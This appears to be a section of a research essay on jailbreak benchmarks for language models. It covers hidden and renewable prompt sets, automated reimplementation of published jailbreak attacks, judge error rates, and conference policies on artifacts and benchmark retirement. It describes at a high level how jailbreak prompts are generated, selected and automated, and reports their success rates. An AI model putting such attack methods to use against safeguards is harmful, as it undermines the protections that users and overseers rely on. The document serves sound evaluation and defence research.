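NeurIPS has adopted a broadly similar rule for its Evaluations & Datasets track, where reviewers of benchmark papers must assess whether the authors have dealt adequately with saturation and overfitting. But NeurIPS (2026) advises authors to choose a track by their main contribution, and a paper that uses evaluation mainly as evidence for a new method belongs in the main track. The rule would therefore not apply to typical defence papers, which matter most here.

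### The 2019 checklist for defences

Researchers have tried to improve testing through written advice before. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, drew up a checklist for people who build or review defences against adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model go wrong. They were responding to a run of defences that other researchers had quickly shown to be badly tested. Much of their advice applies to jailbreaks too:

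- State what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.
- Design attacks for the particular defence, because existing attacks with default settings are not enough.
- Use attacks that really differ from each other, and don't rely only on those used in training.
- Check that attacks succeed more often when the attacker has more freedom.
- Release the code and the trained model.
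- Before comparing a defence with an older one, make sure nobody has broken the older one.

No item on the checklist names a dataset that authors should use, so a team could follow all of this advice and still test with AdvBench prompts.

Carlini and colleagues warn against treating the list as a pass/fail test. They say that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item, and that some of the strongest defences of the time did not. The first item under "severe flaws" is an instruction not to follow the list mindlessly. A conference that turned the list into a tick-box form would be doing roughly what they advised against.

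It is unclear whether the checklist changed practice. One way to find out would be to count how many defence papers used an adaptive attack before and after February 2019. The language-model defences that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke in 2025 are indirect evidence that the checklist's central advice had not become routine in that field six years later. Image researchers may have paid more attention to it, and some authors may have used it to find a flaw and then dropped the paper, which would leave no published record.

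### Keeping the test hidden

Another approach is to change the tests so that developers can't train on them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a partly hidden test from MLCommons, a consortium that runs shared benchmarks for the AI industry. It came out in October 2026.

The team started with about 12,000 prompts from a public practice set and ran them on 12 models. They kept prompts that had drawn an unsafe answer from at least two models, and ranked these by how many models had answered safely. Two people then chose 24 prompts in each of 11 categories of harm, 264 in all. This method excludes requests that every model refuses, which are a common fault in the old sets.

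Each model receives every request twice or more, once in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The same automated judge scores all the answers. It asks whether an answer treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gives practical help. The main result is the resilience gap:

$$\text{gap} = \text{safe answers}_{\text{plain}} - \text{safe answers}_{\text{attacked}}$$

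where both terms are percentages of all answers. Across eight open models, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, so the average gap was 7.57 points.

The gap is easy to misread on its own. Suppose attacks raise model A's rate of unsafe answers from 2% to 20%, and model B's from 30% to 35%. Model B has a much smaller gap, but it gives more unsafe answers both with and without attacks. MLCommons therefore also grades each model by comparing its rate of unsafe answers with a fixed reference model's. Three of the five larger models had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. These models may be robust, but they may also have failed to understand the rewritten requests or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, and the judge may have misread their answers.

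MLCommons publishes its scoring rules, its judge's measured error rates and the broad categories of attack. It withholds the names of the specific attacks, the rewritten prompts, the code and the judge's settings, so developers can't train on the exact test or tune a model to the judge. They could still train on the plain requests, which come from the public practice set. MLCommons plans to take these requests from a private set in future versions.

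Secrecy makes the results hard to check, and the judge's error rates show why this matters. In tests against human labels, the judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. If those rates held across the benchmark and α were the true share of unsafe answers, the reported share would be

$$0.836\,\alpha + 0.379\,(1-\alpha)$$

which can't be lower than 37.9%. Yet the reported share was only 18.65% under attack. The judge must therefore have behaved quite differently on the benchmark's own answers, perhaps because the labelled ones were harder to classify. An outsider can't investigate without access to the answers.

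Maple and colleagues also disclose that one of the eight models they tested, a Qwen model, had written the prompts for one of the attacks. They noticed this only after running the benchmark, and calculated that leaving the attack out would not change the model's grade. Nobody outside the team could have spotted the overlap, because the attacks are secret.

MLCommons says it will let authorised auditors and researchers see the full evidence under controlled conditions. So far, one of its member organisations has reviewed the attack code. A reviewer with no stake in the results would be more convincing. For example, one of the paper's authors works at Google DeepMind, and two of the eight models are Google's. This isn't evidence of bias, but a public benchmark would let sceptics check for themselves.

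Keeping its test prompts hidden also limits which models MLCommons can test. For now, it has left out closed commercial models, which are the ones most people use, partly because it can't control what happens to prompts sent to another company's servers.

### Replacing the prompts

Benchmark makers could also accept that prompts will leak and keep replacing them. Zhang and colleagues designed Jailbreak Distillation to reduce the work this takes. It starts with a list of harmful requests (200 from HarmBench) and runs existing automated attacks on a few small "development" models to produce a large pool of attack prompts. A selection rule then picks 500 of them to use on every model under test. The attacks need a lot of computing, but they run only once, while the benchmark is being built. Making a new version mostly requires computing time.

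The results depend on the selection rule. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each set of prompts drew harmful answers from ten other models, and how many of the 45 possible pairs of models it could tell apart. A pair counted if the 95% confidence intervals of the two success rates did not overlap. Converted from percentages into pairs, the results for single prompts were:

| Prompts | Average ASR | Pairs told apart (of 45) |
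|---|---|---|
| Plain HarmBench requests | 18.4% | 34 |
| Random choice from the pool | 53.1% | 39 |
| Best prompts for each request | 73.3% | 38 |
| Prompts that beat the most development models | 81.8% | 32 |

The prompts that succeeded most often were the least useful for distinguishing models, slightly less useful than even plain HarmBench requests, because scores were so close to the maximum. A high success rate is therefore a poor reason to prefer a new benchmark for ranking models.

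Renewal is useful only if successive versions give similar rankings. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark without any of its original prompts and compared how the two versions ranked the ten models. Four of the 45 pairs changed order. The usual measure of agreement, Kendall's τ, is

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{2 \times 4}{45} \approx 0.82$$

where 1 means identical rankings. That is good agreement, but both versions began with the same HarmBench requests. The result shows that the attack prompts are replaceable, and leaves open whether rankings would survive a new set of underlying requests. A developer who had trained a model to refuse the HarmBench topics could still have an advantage on every new version. The method works with any starting list, so its users could fix this by writing new requests.

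Hiding prompts and replacing them work better together. Carlini and colleagues say that any secret a defence relies on must be easy to replace and that an attacker must not be able to extract it. The same reasoning applies to hidden tests, but prompts sent to a commercial model fail the second condition because the developer can record them. The test's owner therefore needs a quick way to make new ones. The owner could keep the current version private and publish it once a replacement is ready. Outsiders could then check old results after a delay, though somebody would have to pay for each new version.

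Academics would get limited credit for a private held-out test at NeurIPS. Under its 2026 rules, a paper may describe one, but the paper's main contribution must be the released part. NeurIPS allows restricted access to a dataset only as an exception, where the public good requires it. These rules protect reproducibility, but they also encourage researchers to build the kind of public list that ends up in training data.

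### Cheaper comparison with older attacks

Many researchers use AdvBench because older results were measured on it, so making it easier to rerun older methods on newer tests would weaken one of the main reasons for keeping it. Such reruns used to take a lot of work. Carlini and colleagues mention a team that tested defences from ICLR 2018 and spent five times as long re-implementing them as evaluating their security.

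*Jailbreak Foundry* automates much of this. One language model reads a jailbreak paper and writes a plan, another turns the plan into code, and a third checks the code against the plan. This took 28 minutes per attack on average. All the attacks then run in the same software, with the same judge.

The copies are fairly accurate. Their success rates were on average only 0.26 points higher than the published ones, but individual errors ranged from 16 points too low to 20 points too high. Ignoring direction, the typical error was 5.7 points. A new attack that beats a copy by seven points may therefore not beat the original.

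For now, the project favours the old benchmarks, because it accepted only papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench and uses AdvBench for its standard comparison. But its software allows the dataset to be replaced. If the project also published the attacks' success rates on a newer prompt set, a team could leave out AdvBench and still compare its results with those of many older attacks.

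That would not help with GCG, because *Jailbreak Foundry* covers only attacks that work through a model's inputs and outputs. Making attacks easier to run also makes them easier to misuse, a risk noted in the project's impact statement.

### Credit for tests, repairs and shared code

Conferences have done the most to reward people who build or examine tests. For 2026, NeurIPS renamed its Datasets & Benchmarks track "Evaluations & Datasets" and widened it. In its call for papers, NeurIPS (2026) invites studies of saturation, repeats of earlier evaluations and negative results. Submissions need not outperform earlier work, so a careful paper on AdvBench's flaws would qualify.

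The new track should increase the supply of good tests, but it does not give researchers a reason to use them. JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT were both published through the old track in 2024 and are now among the legacy sets. It is not clear that a shortage of tests was the problem, since researchers already had plenty of jailbreak benchmarks.

People who repeat other researchers' work also have a new outlet. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began at ICLR in 2018, is an official part of NeurIPS for the first time this month. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) explains that the field's usual standard of novelty does not easily reward such studies. To take part, authors must first have their paper accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). The journal also awards some accepted papers a "Reproducibility Certification" (TMLR, 2026). A paper that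 reruns old attacks on new models could be published this way, which partly makes up for the harm that a stricter novelty test would do.

Researchers still get little credit for routine maintenance. According to the NeurIPS reviewing guide, a software tool should go "meaningfully" beyond existing ones, so someone who spends a month getting an old benchmark to run again would struggle to publish the result. Repairs matter because people tend to adopt benchmarks with working code. A conference track could accept short reports on major repairs, with the maintainers as authors, though reviewers would have more papers to read.

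Security conferences focus on sharing artifacts, meaning the code, data and other material behind a paper. A committee checks the artifacts, and papers that pass can earn a badge. Of the three conferences described here, USENIX Security has the strictest policy. For its 2026 symposium, it said it would reject even accepted papers if their authors withheld artifacts without a satisfactory reason, such as a licence or an ethical concern. Its *Submission instructions* require the committee to confirm that the artifacts are available, but checks that they work and reproduce the results are optional. For 2027, IEEE S&P strongly encourages authors to share artifacts, and NDSS's *Artifact Evaluation* makes submitting them optional.

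*Jailbreak Foundry* offers some evidence that sharing code helps others reproduce attacks. For five attacks, the system built one version from the paper alone and another from the paper and the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. Five attacks are too few for a precise estimate, but a team that works only from a paper could easily underestimate an older attack and so exaggerate its own improvement.

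A badge doesn't measure whether the test was a good one. A paper that used 50 AdvBench requests and searched the answers for refusal phrases could earn every badge, because another team would get the same numbers. The USENIX policy is a more interesting model for a benchmark rule, because authors must either do what the conference asks or give a reason it accepts. A conference could apply the same requirement to the use of newer prompt sets.

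### Retirement dates

The makers of a prompt set could also say in advance when people should stop using it to rank models. An author who left the set out could then cite that advice, which a reviewer would find harder to dismiss than the author's opinion. NeurIPS does not ask for such a date in its 2026 call for papers, reviewing guide or FAQ. It does ask that new datasets remain available for the long term, but a set can stay available after people stop ranking models with it, and they would still need the old prompts to check old results.

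A fixed retirement date is simple but arbitrary, since a set might stop being useful within six months or still be useful after five years. It would be better to retire a set when it no longer distinguishes between models, and the pair count that Zhang and colleagues used would be one way to decide. The makers could test ten recent models every year and withdraw the set from rankings once it separated fewer than half of the 45 pairs.

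Plain AdvBench requests would already fail. Golchin and Wetter published the success rates of ten models on the 207 distinct requests. With standard 95% (Wilson) intervals, the results separate only 17 of the 45 pairs of models, and 15 of those 17 involve Grok 4 or Llama 3.3, the two models that did worst. Plain HarmBench requests separated 34 pairs in tests by Zhang and colleagues, although the models in those tests were different and mostly older.

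The rule would have to apply to each combination of request set and attack, because old requests can still show differences between attacks. *Jailbreak Foundry* tested 30 attacks on GPT-5.1 using AdvBench requests, and their success rates ranged from 0% to 94%.
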